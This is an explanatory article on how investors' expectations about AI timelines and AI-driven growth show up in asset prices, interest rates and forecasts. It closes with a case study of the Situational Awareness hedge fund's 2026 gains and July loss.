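# Investor Forecasts of AI-Driven Growth and Whether Markets Price In Short AI Timelines

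## What would it mean for markets to price in short AI timelines?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, although almost every forecaster defines it differently. Economists tend to ask about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Someone with short timelines believes that AGI or transformative AI will probably arrive within about ten years.

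If that belief is right, many financial assets are worth more or less than they would be in an ordinary future, and investors have good reason to work out the difference. Market prices therefore offer a check on the forecasts, because investors lose money when they are wrong. In a widely read 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called their reading of one such price, the long-term interest rate, the best outside evidence then available on AI timelines. Investors have "priced in" an event when prices already reflect its probability. Telling whether they have done so for AI requires knowing how that probability affects prices and what else affects them.

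### How a probability gets into a price

A share or a bond is a claim on future payments. To value one, an investor lists what it might pay in each possible future, multiplies each payment by the probability of that future, marks it down for the wait, and adds up the results. The yearly rate of the markdown is the discount rate. At a rate of 5%, a payment of 105 due next year is worth 100 today.

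A share might be worth 100 today if the future turns out ordinary and 500 if AI progress is fast. Investors who put the probability of fast AI at 5% will pay 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 500 = 120. At 25%, they will pay 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 500 = 200. An outsider who knows both values can use the price to calculate the probability investors assign to fast AI.

In practice, nobody knows what the share would be worth in the fast-AI future. If rivals took most of the profit, it might be worth only 180 instead of 500. A 25% probability of that future would then give a price of 120, the same as a 5% probability with a value of 500. So investors could be pricing the share at 120 because they see a small chance of enormous profits or a one-in-four chance of modest ones.

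The discount rate makes share prices hard to interpret in a similar way. If the 100 and the 500 are payments due in ten years and the discount rate is 5%, the share is worth about 74 to investors who give fast AI a 5% probability and about 123 to investors who give it 25%. But if investors who moved from 5% to 25% also began to discount at 10.5%, the share would still be worth about 74. The probability and the discount rate could rise together because, on the leading argument, people who expect AI to make them much richer or kill them have less reason to save, which pushes interest rates up.

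Chow and colleagues explain that market prices weight each possible future by its probability and by the value of an extra dollar in it. An extra dollar is worth less to investors in a world where everyone has become rich than in a recession. Suppose a share pays 500 if fast AI arrives and 100 otherwise, and investors think fast AI has a 25% chance but value a dollar half as much in that future. The weights, rescaled to add up to one, become roughly 14% and 86%, and the share trades at 157. Someone who inferred the probability directly from the price would get 14%, although investors believe 25%. The error can also run the other way. Investors who expect AI to take their jobs may value a dollar in that future twice as much, because the payment would act as insurance. The same 25% belief then produces a price of 260, and the inferred probability would be 40%.

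The same logic explains the equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds. Shares tend to fall in recessions, when people need money most, so investors pay less for them than the probabilities alone would justify and earn more on average. Analysts usually account for this through the discount rate, which for a share is roughly the interest rate on safe bonds plus the equity premium.

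### Whose probability it is

The example assumed that investors agreed. Chow and colleagues describe an asset price as roughly an average of investors' views, weighted by wealth. If investors with 90% of the wealth give fast AI a 5% probability and the rest give it 25%, the average is 7% and the share trades at 128. A few well-informed engineers therefore barely affect the price unless they have a great deal of money or can persuade those who do.

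The efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that prices nevertheless reflect available information, because investors buy and sell for profit. An investor with good grounds for 25% thinks a share at 120 is a bargain and buys it. Others who learn of those grounds do the same, and their buying raises the price until the share is no longer a bargain. "Available" usually means public, so the hypothesis does not imply that prices reflect what only an AI company's staff know.

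Chow and colleagues take the hypothesis as a reasonable starting point and offer believers in short timelines two explanations for low interest rates. Either transformative AI is not close, or investors are mistaken and, by the paper's rough estimate, missing at least $1 trillion in profit in the US Treasury market alone. The second explanation is possible because investors who know that a price is wrong cannot always profit from correcting it.

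### Real interest rates

The nominal interest rate is the rate stated on a loan. Someone who lends $100 at 4.5% gets back $104.50 after a year. The real interest rate is the nominal rate minus expected inflation. If the lender expects prices to rise by 2.5%, the real rate is about 2%, so the lender expects to be able to buy about 2% more at the end of the year than at the start. Research on AI and interest rates focuses on real rates because nominal rates can rise simply when investors expect higher inflation.

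For most of history, economists had to estimate real interest rates by guessing what inflation people expected, and Chow and colleagues think the results were mostly uninformative. Since the late 1990s, the US Treasury has sold Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), bonds whose payments rise with inflation. Their yield, the yearly return to a buyer who holds them to the end, is a market measure of the real interest rate that doesn't require guessing expected inflation. Comparable British data go back to 1985.

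Breakeven inflation is the yield on an ordinary Treasury bond minus the yield on TIPS of the same length. If an ordinary ten-year bond yields 4.5% and ten-year TIPS yield 2%, breakeven inflation is 2.5%. TIPS will return more than the ordinary bond if inflation averages above 2.5%, and less if it averages below. Ordinary yields can rise because the TIPS yield rises or because breakeven inflation rises. Analysts separate the two because only a rise in the TIPS yield bears directly on whether investors expect AI to change real growth.

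TIPS yields are imperfect measures too. TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasuries, and long bonds carry a term premium, the extra yield investors ask for holding one long bond instead of a series of short ones. Chow and colleagues accept these flaws and use the raw yields, arguing that AI-driven growth of 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, would affect yields far more than the flaws do. That argument is reasonable for 30% growth but weaker for slower growth.

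### Capability, growth and profit

The phrase "fast AI" in the example covers separate beliefs about when AI systems will be able to do a given range of work, how much faster the economy will grow once they can, and which companies, if any, will keep the gains as profit. An investor can hold any of these beliefs without the others, and different assets respond to different ones.

Economists do not assume that highly capable AI would bring very rapid growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) criticize debates that treat the pace of AI progress, its economic effects and the right policy response as a single question. They asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about each separately. In one scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 while matching human workers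 on cost and reliability. The economists expected US growth of only 3.5% a year in that scenario. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement was mostly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was for world growth of 7.4% a year five years after AGI. Only 35 people had answered, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 3.4% to 11.6%. Growth figures that assume something like AGI therefore include 3.5%, 7.4% and, in the case that Chow and colleagues analyse, 30%. A bond investor who agreed with the most optimistic AI engineers about capability, but with the economists about growth, would see little reason to demand a much higher real yield.

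AI can also raise growth without earning AI companies large profits. Halperin, now an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave the AI industry looking like Uber and Lyft, which make money but far less than Google. Customers would then keep most of the gains, and real interest rates might rise while AI companies' shares disappointed. When he spoke in September 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded, so investors could back them only indirectly.

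The opposite combination is just as possible. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, took in $96 billion in a single quarter of 2026, more than double the figure of a year before. It earns this money when its customers build data centres, whether or not the models running in them later speed up the economy. Its share price could accurately reflect several more years of orders and almost no expectation about AGI.

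Roytburg's story includes a small example of prices moving on profit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared over a holiday weekend that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra had achieved AGI. On the next trading day Nvidia fell 2%, while CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. The analyst Gil Luria interpreted this as investors rewarding the companies most exposed to OpenAI. If he is right, traders were reacting to who was ahead, a much narrower question than whether AGI had arrived.

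Chow and colleagues point out that high share prices can reflect only hopes that AI will go well, because shares would pay no one if AI caused human extinction.

### How far apart the forecasters are

Serious forecasters disagree by decades even on capability alone. The shortest well-known timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. As late as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly moved. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought the dates forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They define this as roughly the point when an AI company would sooner fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best humans in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate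 all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Under the most aggressive of the group's August models, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They published in a hurry and say the modelling may contain errors.

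Outsiders cannot check the whole case because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, as the blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi shares the alarm but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam rejects the method in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside those companies show AI managing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap widened between June and October.

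The AI Futures forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development, but market prices do not. Investors who expect governments or companies to slow development can therefore accept the group's modelling in full and still pay less than the forecast would imply.

Metaculus's forecast falls in the middle, with a median date of 8 November 2030 for the first "general AI system" as of 26 October 2026. The middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The median was 2033 as recently as February, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines* by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. To qualify, a single software system must, among other things, pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who are trying to expose it as an AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria, which 80,000 Hours considers a poor definition. A companion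 Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which has a lower bar, had a median of 3 September 2027 in October, compared with June 2028 four months earlier.

The longest of the current timelines comes from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May. The forecasts concern a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

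Question wording accounts for part of the spread in forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed published AI researchers in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked the similar-sounding question of when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098.

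Some forecasts give no definition to compare. Nathan Benaich, an investor at Air Street Capital, ended the predictions in his October *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that nobody can score this prediction a year later without a definition.

Definitions do not explain all of the difference between the forecasts, though. The Metaculus forecast implies about a 75% chance that general AI arrives by October 2036, ten years out. The expert panel's median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, assuming it arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about 20% by 2039 and less by 2036. These are not probabilities of the future in which the share is worth 500, because general AI by some date need not bring fast growth or large profits to that company. If they were, the share would be worth 400 to the Metaculus crowd and at most 180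 to the panel.

The panel's figure is probably somewhat out of date, since it predates both the autumn's new models and the METR report. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but were still too slow. Underestimating progress over 18 months is a reason to move the panel's dates slightly earlier, but it does not establish a date of 2027.

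### Where researchers look for investors' beliefs

Researchers infer investors' beliefs about AI from share prices, real interest rates and price moves on AI news. Share prices are the most visible of these but the hardest to interpret, because they combine expectations about capability, growth and profit with the discount rate. Real interest rates don't depend on which company wins, and they should respond to a threat of extinction as well as to growth, but many things unrelated to AI also move them. Price moves in the hours or days after a model release or an announcement are easier to attribute to AI, but they show only how investors' beliefs changed. If investors already expected the news, prices will hardly move, however much AI they had priced in.

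## How much growth do banks, fund managers and economists expect from AI?

In most published forecasts, AI adds between a tenth of a percentage point and a few points a year to growth, far below the 30% growth that Chow and colleagues consider. The economists Haskel and Corrado note that estimates of how much AI will add to labour productivity growth (growth in output per hour of work) over the next decade range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year. Most of these estimates use the same method, task accounting, so much of the disagreement is about which numbers to put into it.

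### How task accounting works

The method treats the economy as a list of tasks, such as drafting a contract or laying bricks. The forecaster estimates what share of these tasks AI could do, weighting each task by its share of the economy. The forecaster then estimates what share of those tasks would be cheaper to automate than to leave to people within the forecast period, and the average cost saving when AI takes over a task or speeds it up. Multiplying the three estimates gives a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The forecaster spreads this gain over the years firms need to adopt the technology.

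The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He calculates that AI could affect 19.9% of the economy's tasks, and that automating 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, would be profitable within ten years. AI would cut the cost of each by about 14%, so total factor productivity (TFP) would rise by about 0.66% over the decade (4.6% × 14%, before rounding), or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

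The multiplication works because of Hulten's theorem. If $4.60 of every $100 of output comes from the affected tasks, and those tasks become 14% cheaper, the economy frees about 65 cents' worth of workers and equipment, which can produce about 65 cents more of something else. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) limits this to cases where AI's effects come from cost savings on individual tasks.

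The abstract of the first draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave a slightly higher ceiling of 0.71%. Acemoglu thinks even that may be too high because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. He expects smaller savings on tasks where success depends on context and can't be measured objectively.

### The Goldman Sachs forecast of 2023

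A year before Acemoglu's draft, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They used a US government database that describes the tasks in more than 900 occupations and rates their difficulty from 1 to 7. They judged that AI could automate 13 of 39 kinds of work activity, up to difficulty level 4, and left out jobs done mainly outdoors or by physical labour. On these assumptions, AI could do a quarter of current US work, with shares of 46% in office and administrative support and 4% in installation, maintenance and repair.

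In their baseline, AI replaces about 7% of workers, most of whom find new jobs that are only slightly less productive. Another 63% keep their jobs and become more productive, at a rate taken from earlier studies of firms that adopted AI. Those studies found gains of 2 to 3 percentage points a year, but they date from 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and Hatzius and colleagues accept that it is hard to extrapolate from them. In total, AI adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years. That would double the recent rate and roughly match the boosts that followed the electric motor and the personal computer.

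The ten years begin only when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. Electricity and computers reached that level of adoption about 20 years after the breakthrough.

The estimate also depended heavily on its assumptions. If AI could handle only tasks as hard as skimming a short article for its main point, the boost would fall to 0.3 points. If it could analyse the cost of medical care across all US hospitals, the boost would be 2.9 points. Spreading the gains over 20 years would halve the boost. Hatzius and colleagues considered the effects too uncertain to include in the bank's ordinary economic forecasts.

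### Why the two estimates differ

The headline figures of 0.07 and 1.5 exaggerate the gap, because the first measures TFP and the second measures labour productivity, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. Acemoglu estimates the total effect on GDP at 1.1% and Goldman at 15%, according to *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*, a press account of the bank's 2024 reply to him.

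Much of the remaining gap comes from the share of tasks. Replacing Acemoglu's 4.6% with Goldman's 25%, and changing nothing else, would raise his estimate from 1.1% to about 6%. The difference between 6% and 15% depends mostly on what happens to people whose work AI takes over. Goldman assumes that they move to other productive work and that new kinds of work appear, while Acemoglu counts neither effect. Goldman attributes over 80% of the gap to these assumptions and the share of tasks, and the rest to smaller differences over cost savings and the productivity of remaining workers.

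The two forecasts also cover different periods. Acemoglu estimates the effect of what will be profitable to automate within the next ten years, while Goldman estimates AI's effect once adoption is widespread. Goldman's economists conceded that automating many of the tasks in their forecast is not yet cost-effective and may not become so within ten years. An investor could therefore accept Acemoglu's figure for the coming decade and Goldman's for a later one.

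Goldman's forecast also depends on an assumption about what AI can do. Hatzius and colleagues set their baseline at difficulty level 4 in 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then, which favours the higher figures. If 2026 systems can reliably do work at level 6, the bank's model implies a boost of nearly 3 percentage points, but only after firms adopt them.

### Later forecasts and revisions

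Goldman added AI to its ordinary forecasts seven months after the first report, at a much lower figure. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman lifts US, global long-term growth forecasts on AI boost* (2023) says the effect starts in 2027 in the United States and 2028 in the euro area. The bank expects AI to add 0.4 points to US growth by 2034 and an average of 0.3 points in other advanced economies, according to Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*. The 1.5-point figure applies after widespread adoption, which may still be incomplete in 2034.

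In June 2026, Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of the share of US jobs that generative AI could displace from 6–7% to over 9%, or about 15 million workers, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*. In the bank's 2023 model, more displacement meant faster productivity growth, 2.4 points instead of 1.5 in the highest case. But the new estimate uses a different method, which tracks workers leaving existing jobs, so it does not directly imply higher growth.

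Economists have also rerun Acemoglu's formula with other inputs. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, read the evidence on tasks and costs differently and got 0.68 points a year, roughly ten times his result. That is the lower of the two figures that *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists for them. They also compared AI with past technological revolutions, which gave 0.8 to 1.3 points. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, economists at the OECD, put the gain to TFP at 0.25 to 0.6 points in a 2024 paper. The abstract of a later version, quoted by himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*, gives 0.3 to 0.9 points.

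Haskel and Corrado work out AI's effect on growth from how much firms invest in software, research and data. Their central estimate is that AI adds as much as 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to the abstract of a talk by Haskel at the research institute MS2Discovery.

Fund managers also use these estimates, sometimes carelessly. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), a chart from the asset manager Apollo, lists 0.2 to 0.4 points for Aghion and Bunel, who estimate at least 0.68. It also lists a peak of 0.1 to 0.2 points for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania.

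| Forecast | Added growth, points a year | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | US TFP | Next ten years |
| Penn Wharton, listed by Apollo Academy | 0.1–0.2 at the peak | Productivity | Next 10–20 years |
| OECD economists, quoted by himaginary | 0.3–0.9 | TFP | Next ten years |
| Goldman Sachs, ordinary forecast | 0.4 | US GDP | By 2034 |
| Anthropic, described in *AI Economics* (2026) | 0.7–1.8 | Productivity | Next ten years |
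| Aghion and Bunel, from past revolutions | 0.8–1.3 | Productivity | Next ten years |
| Haskel and Corrado, via MS2Discovery | Up to 1.0 | US labour productivity | Long run |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 1.5 (0.3–3.0) | US labour productivity | Ten years after wide adoption |

Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude, has the clearest interest in a high growth estimate. It uses the same framework as Acemoglu but takes its inputs from records of how customers use Claude. Those records show what people do with the model but are weaker evidence of whether its answers were good enough to save a firm money.

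Goldman's financial interest is less direct. Its 2023 report discloses that the bank may trade the securities of companies it covers and pays analysts partly from profits that include investment banking. Clients' excitement about AI helps both the trading and investment banking businesses. But the bank has also published some of the most disappointing figures on AI's effects so far, so its forecasts are not simply sales material. The academic economists have no AI product to sell, though those known for a strong position have reputations to protect.

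### Why the method cannot produce 10% growth

Task accounting estimates a one-time gain. Output ends up 1% or 15% higher than it would have been. Growth is faster while the gain arrives, then returns to its old rate.

If AI did its share of tasks at no cost and the freed workers all moved to the remaining work, Acemoglu's 4.6% share would raise output by about 4.8% over ten years, or half a point a year. Goldman's 25% share would raise it by a third, or 2.9 points a year. Goldman's broadest scenario, in which AI works together with robots, covers 35% of work and would add 4.4 points a year. Adding 10 points a year for ten years would make output 2.6 times as high as it would otherwise be, which would require AI to take over about 61% of all work at no cost within the decade.

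In practice the gains would be smaller, because AI isn't free and people change what they spend on. When AI makes legal drafting cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on things AI has not improved, such as care for the elderly. The parts of the economy that improve slowly then count for more in total growth. The OECD economists expect this, known as the Baumol effect, to limit the gain.

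Jones and Tonetti object that counting only a one-off saving misses the main benefit of automation. A firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year across the sectors Jones and Tonetti study. If that gap held for a quarter of the economy's work, growth would be about 0.75 points higher every year for as long as those tasks kept their share of the economy. Even at full automation, the same gap would add only 3 points.

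### Models with full automation

Forecasts of 10% growth or more instead assume that AI can replace people in nearly all work, including research. At present a firm gains little from buying more machines than its workers can use, and the number of workers grows slowly. If machines could do the workers' jobs, this limit would disappear, and each year's output could go into building more machines, which would produce still more.

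Suppose that in a fully automated economy, a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, people invest 30% of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. For every dollar of machines, people then add 15 cents of new ones and 5 cents' worth wears out, so the economy grows by 10% a year for as long as these conditions last. If a dollar's worth of machines produced only 33 cents, growth would be about 5%. Full automation therefore leads to 10% growth only if machines are productive enough and people invest enough.

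Automating research adds another feedback loop, in which more output pays for more AI researchers, whose discoveries raise output again. If the difficulty of making discoveries does not rise too quickly, each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of this kind, which Karger and colleagues place at the optimistic end of the research on AI and growth. In Korinek's own model of an economy after AGI, productivity grows by more than 18% a year, and wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. In a model by the researcher Caleb Maresca, described in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, growth rises from 2% to 11%.

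These results follow from near-complete automation, which the models assume rather than predict. Erdil and Besiroglu, who set out the case for explosive growth, put the odds of it happening by 2100 at about 50% if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed. Regulation, physical limits or a failure to control the AI systems could prevent such growth.

The blog post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for leaving out AI's effect on research, and argues that AI could double productivity growth just by letting scientists rely more on computing power, without replacing them. This is a fair objection to reading his 0.07 points as a forecast of AI's total effect, but it doesn't undermine his estimate of what cheaper office tasks will add over ten years.

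Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas have charted the most extreme outcomes for GDP per person. They consider a "technological singularity", in which machines improve themselves at an accelerating rate. In the benign version, machines become able to produce everything and scarcity ends, so income per person rises sharply. In the other, machines turn on people and humanity dies out, which takes GDP per person to zero. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, so an investor would still have to decide how likely each one is.

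### What economists and official forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and several hundred members of the public to forecast outcomes and give probabilities. The survey took about eight hours on average. The economists gave a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be at least "moderate", a scenario in which AI can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days. They gave a 14% chance to the "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks.

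Despite this, their median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year, both for 2025–2029 and for 2045–2049, compared with an average of 2.4% over the previous five years. The economists mostly explained the small difference by delay, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

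In the rapid scenario, the economists' median growth forecast for 2045–2049 was 3.5%, with a range from 1% to 7%. The AI specialists expected 5.3%, with a range from 2.3% to 9.3%. Their pooled answers give roughly a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more in that scenario.

Karger and colleagues invited thousands of experts, but few completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and region made little difference to the growth forecasts. The survey closed in February, so respondents had not seen the models released later in 2026.

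Most official forecasts are lower still. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5% for 2025–2029 with nine other forecasts of US growth. Eight, including those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and Goldman Sachs, were between 1.9% and 2.1%, while the White House budget office forecast 2.8%. The CBO, which advises Congress, expected TFP to grow by an average of 0.82% a year in 2025–2029 and about 1.1% in the late 2040s, compared with the economists' 1.2% and 1.5%.

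These are forecasts of total growth, so they do not show how much comes from AI, but a total of about 2% leaves little room for a large effect before 2030. Goldman Sachs' *What is the US economy's potential growth rate?* (2025) forecasts 2.1% for 2025–2029. This is close to the others because the bank expects growth to pick up later, in the early 2030s, as AI contributes more.

### What US productivity data show so far

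Goldman found that US labour productivity outside farming grew by an average of 2% a year over the five years to late 2025, compared with about 1.5% before the pandemic. The bank thinks AI probably accounts for part of the improvement in the technology industry.

AI probably explains little of that half-point rise, because the five years began well before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. In 2024 Joseph Briggs, who co-wrote the 2023 report, said in Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP* that he did not expect a big impact on productivity until firms used AI much more in regular work. Fortune (2026) reported that the bank still saw no widespread productivity gains in March 2026.

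Spending on data centres adds to GDP whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. It adds less than the amount spent because much of the equipment is imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, pointed out in Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year* that a lot of American AI investment adds to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea. By September 2026, Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) put the net contribution to US growth at about 0.1 percentage points.

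None of this refutes any of the forecasts yet. Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year would be too small to detect in national statistics, which move by more than that for many other reasons. Goldman's 1.5 points would be obvious, but the bank expects them only after about half of businesses have adopted the technology. In its ordinary forecast, AI starts to show in US GDP in 2027, at about 0.1 points. The 0.4 points it expects by 2034 would still be smaller than the half-point rise in labour productivity growth that economists cannot yet attribute to AI.

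## How do funds turn a forecast of fast AI progress into investments?

A fund manager who expects fast AI progress still has to work out which companies will earn more because of it and whether their shares are cheap enough to be worth owning. A fund can get either judgement wrong and lose money even if its AI forecast is correct.

### From a forecast to a position

Suppose a manager is sure that AI will be able to do most office work by 2028. Businesses would still have to buy the systems and trust them with real work. If adoption takes as long as it did with electricity, a fund that bought shares in 2026 expecting sales in 2028 will wait much longer for them.

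Adoption also has to bring in revenue. If customers use ten times as much AI while competition cuts the price by 90%, AI companies' sales stay the same. The BlackRock Investment Institute, the research arm of the world's largest asset manager, makes a similar point in its outlook for 2027. It estimates AI use at 35 quadrillion tokens (fragments of text) a month but warns that heavy use does not automatically amount to economic value, according to Business Today's *Beyond AI capex*.

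The manager then asks what AI companies will spend money on and which of those things are scarce, because companies that sell scarce things can raise their prices. Most AI funds have answered with chips, memory, electricity or sites with a grid connection. But high prices also pay for new factories, which end the shortages. The BlackRock institute also thinks falling computing costs could squeeze suppliers' profits, according to UDN's *貝萊德：長線加碼將受惠於 AI 轉型的美股 但短線中性看待美股*.

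Funds then have to choose which companies to invest in. Nebius, an Amsterdam firm that rents out AI computing power, increased its revenue by 571% in the third quarter of 2026. Demand was very strong, but Nebius could not build data centres fast enough to meet it and cut its forecast for the year, as the German investment site Aktiencheck reports in *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026). The shares fell more than 16% in a day.

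A company's share price matters as much to a fund as the company's prospects. If investors already expect profits to triple, and they do triple, shareholders earn only an ordinary return. If profits only double, the shares will probably fall. A fund therefore needs to forecast higher profits than other investors do, and be right.

Suppose each of these five steps (adoption, revenue, shortage, company and price) has an 80% chance of working out once the AI forecast has come true. If the steps are independent, all five work out only about a third of the time.

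The last decision is how much to buy and when. If a share falls by half and then triples, a fund that puts $100 of its own money into it ends up with $150. A fund that borrows another $100 and buys $200 worth has lost all its own money at the low point, because its shares are worth only the $100 it owes. The lender then sells the shares, so the fund gets nothing from the recovery.

### Situational Awareness

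Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund has tried to turn a forecast of fast AI progress into investments more openly than any other. Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until April 2024 and soon afterwards published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, arguing that AGI could arrive within years and reshape the economy and international politics. He expected American companies to spend trillions of dollars on computing power and the electricity to run it. He had never managed money professionally, but later that year he started a fund named after the essay. PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet* (2025) lists the founders of the payments company Stripe among its backers.

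The fund mostly invested in suppliers that AI companies would need no matter which of them won. Suppliers like Nvidia earn money while the data centres are being built, so the fund could rely on fewer of the steps between AI progress and profits, at least for a while. The risk is that orders stop if the AI companies or their lenders lose confidence.

Aktiencheck explains the reasoning behind each of the fund's holdings. Bloom Energy makes fuel cells that generate electricity beside a data centre, for customers who would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. CleanSpark and IREN are bitcoin miners converting their sites, which already have power, into AI data centres. SanDisk makes the flash memory that AI models use in huge quantities. The fund also bought a private stake in Anthropic in early 2025. Against these holdings, it sold short shares in industries that AI might leave behind,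 borrowing the shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

Results were very strong for more than a year. PYMNTS reported a 47% gain in the first half of 2025, compared with 6% for the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. The later figures come from Aktiencheck, IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa*.

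| Period | Return | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first half | +47% | PYMNTS |
| 2025, whole year | +193% | *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* |
| 2026, first half | +439% | IBTimes UK |
| July 2026 | −67% | NDTV Profit |
| July to September 2026 | −65% | IBTimes UK |
| January to September 2026 | +88.5% | IBTimes UK |

On these figures, $100 invested at the start of 2025 had grown to about $550 by the end of September 2026, while $100 invested at the end of June 2026 had fallen to $35.

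### The July loss

According to Aschenbrenner, for every $100 of investors' money, the fund entered July owning $160 of shares and having sold short $100 of others. The short side is supposed to protect a fund when the whole market falls. If both sides had fallen by 35%, the fund would have lost $56 on the shares it owned and gained $35 on the ones it had sold short, for a net loss of $21. If the shares it owned had fallen by 35% while the ones it had sold short rose by 10%, it would have lost $66.

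Something like the second case happened. SK Hynix and Kioxia, memory makers that the fund owned, fell by 55–65%, while some of the software and outsourcing companies it had bet against rose by as much as 50%. Losses this large also increase a fund's debt relative to its capital, even without new borrowing. In the example, the fund would hold $104 of shares with only $34 of investors' money left, a ratio of about three to one. This effect may explain why Aktiencheck reports about four dollars in shares for every dollar of capital.

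The banks that had lent to the fund then demanded more collateral. In a letter to investors at the time, quoted in Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’*, Aschenbrenner described selling pressure on shares that the public associated with the fund. He compared it to a bank run, because each fall in price weakened the fund and so encouraged more selling. On 29 and 30 July, the fund sold most of its public shares, about $16 billion worth, to Ken Griffin's firm Citadel at a discount of roughly 10%. Over the next five trading days, SanDisk rose 33% and CoreWeave 47%, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026). Citadel got rid of more than 80% of the portfolio's risk within weeks.

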